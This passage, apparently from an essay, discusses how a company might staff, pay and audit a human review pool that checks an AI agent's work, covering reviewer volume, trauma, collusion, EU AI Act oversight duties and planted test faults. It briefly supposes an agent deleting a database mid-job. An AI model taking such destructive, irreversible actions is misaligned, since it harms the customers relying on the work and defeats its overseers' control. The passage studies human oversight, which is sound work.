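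Even a paid pool can fall behind. If the agent's output grows tenfold, the same 500 people can check only a tenth of it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) warns that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes too hard for experts to understand, and argues that approval without comprehension is meaningless. A company in this position should release less work or say which work nobody has checked. Reviewing finished work also catches some errors too late, such as an agent deleting a database halfway through a job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while they run, because some of their actions are difficult or impossible to reverse.

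Distressing work needs employees with proper support. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators who said that viewing violent and abusive posts had damaged their mental health. In 2024, lawyers in Kenya filed diagnoses of post-traumatic stress disorder for more than 140 former Facebook moderators. These cases show that the harm can be severe, but not how common it is, because people who sue are more likely to have been harmed. Volunteers can stop whenever they like, but the most committed may be reluctant to. An employer can limit hours, pay for counselling and move people to other tasks without cutting their pay.

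The agent's work may contain customers' private data or unreleased code, which the company can't share with just anyone who signs up. The company needs contracts, background checks and a record of who opened what, so it ends up asking reviewers to accept the obligations of a job.

Some jobs will be beyond the reviewers' skill, and then voting catches fewer faults than a single reviewer would. If each reviewer catches only 40% of the faults in a specialised field, a majority vote of three catches 35%. The company should send such work to a few experts, as it would if no AI had been involved.

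Some reviewers may also want a particular verdict, such as an enthusiast who wants the agent to succeed or a competitor's employee who wants it to fail. Assigning jobs at random limits the damage. If 25 of the 500 reviewers secretly agreed to clear everything, at least two of them would land among the same three reviewers on only 0.7% of jobs. If reviewers could choose their jobs, the 25 could all pick the ones they wanted to clear.

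The law may also rule out casual reviewers. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. A volunteer who can only vote on finished work lacks that authority. For some systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

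The AI Act doesn't specify how many errors an overseer must catch. EU aviation rules go further. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that at many airports, officers who score below a minimum on planted threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

### Fair pay and who applies

At ten minutes a job, 63 jobs take about ten and a half hours a month, so the $200 fee comes to $19 an hour. That is more than the $15 median in the union's survey of US data workers. A university could reasonably offer the Good Judgment Project's $1.60 an hour to people who forecast as a hobby. But a company that sells the agent's work makes money from every fault its reviewers give up their evenings to catch. Unpaid work also favours people who can afford to work for free, which narrows the range of knowledge in the pool.

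The pool costs about $150,000 a month. Fees account for $100,000, and the rest pays specialists $90 an hour to spend half an hour on each of the 1,119 flags. The total comes to roughly $1,700 for each fault caught, which is worth paying to catch a fault that would have exposed customers' data, but not one that would have misaligned a chart.

The best argument against paying is that money attracts people who have no interest in the work and keeps weak workers from leaving, as it did on Quizz. Sehgal and colleagues also found that workers were more likely to use ChatGPT on better-paid tasks. And pay usually comes with controls, which can backfire. *Hiring Intrinsically Motivated Agents* (Leal, 2025) cites an experiment in which employers could set a minimum level of effort, and overall effort fell towards that minimum. Reviewers who must reach a certain score on planted faults might likewise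 do just enough to reach it.

But a flat fee need not reward haste. Reviewers earn the same whether they spend five minutes on a job or fifteen, while a fee per job would pay the faster reviewer three times as much per hour. Piece rates can raise output, and Mao and colleagues cite a car windscreen installer that became 44% more productive after switching from hourly wages to payment per windscreen. But that company discouraged shoddy work, and a badly fitted windscreen is much easier to notice than a fault that a reviewer missed.

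A flat fee doesn't reward care either, and someone could approve all 63 jobs in a few minutes. Planted faults would expose that person within a month, because even 17 are enough to tell a reviewer who catches 80% from one who catches none. The faults also let the company choose reviewers by how well they do the work instead of guessing at their motives. The company could pay applicants to review 25 sample jobs before they join.

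The company could test how pay affects who applies by advertising $100 a month in some randomly chosen cities and $300 in others, then paying everyone it hires $300. Both groups would be doing the same work for the same money, so any difference between their scores on planted faults would come from who applied.
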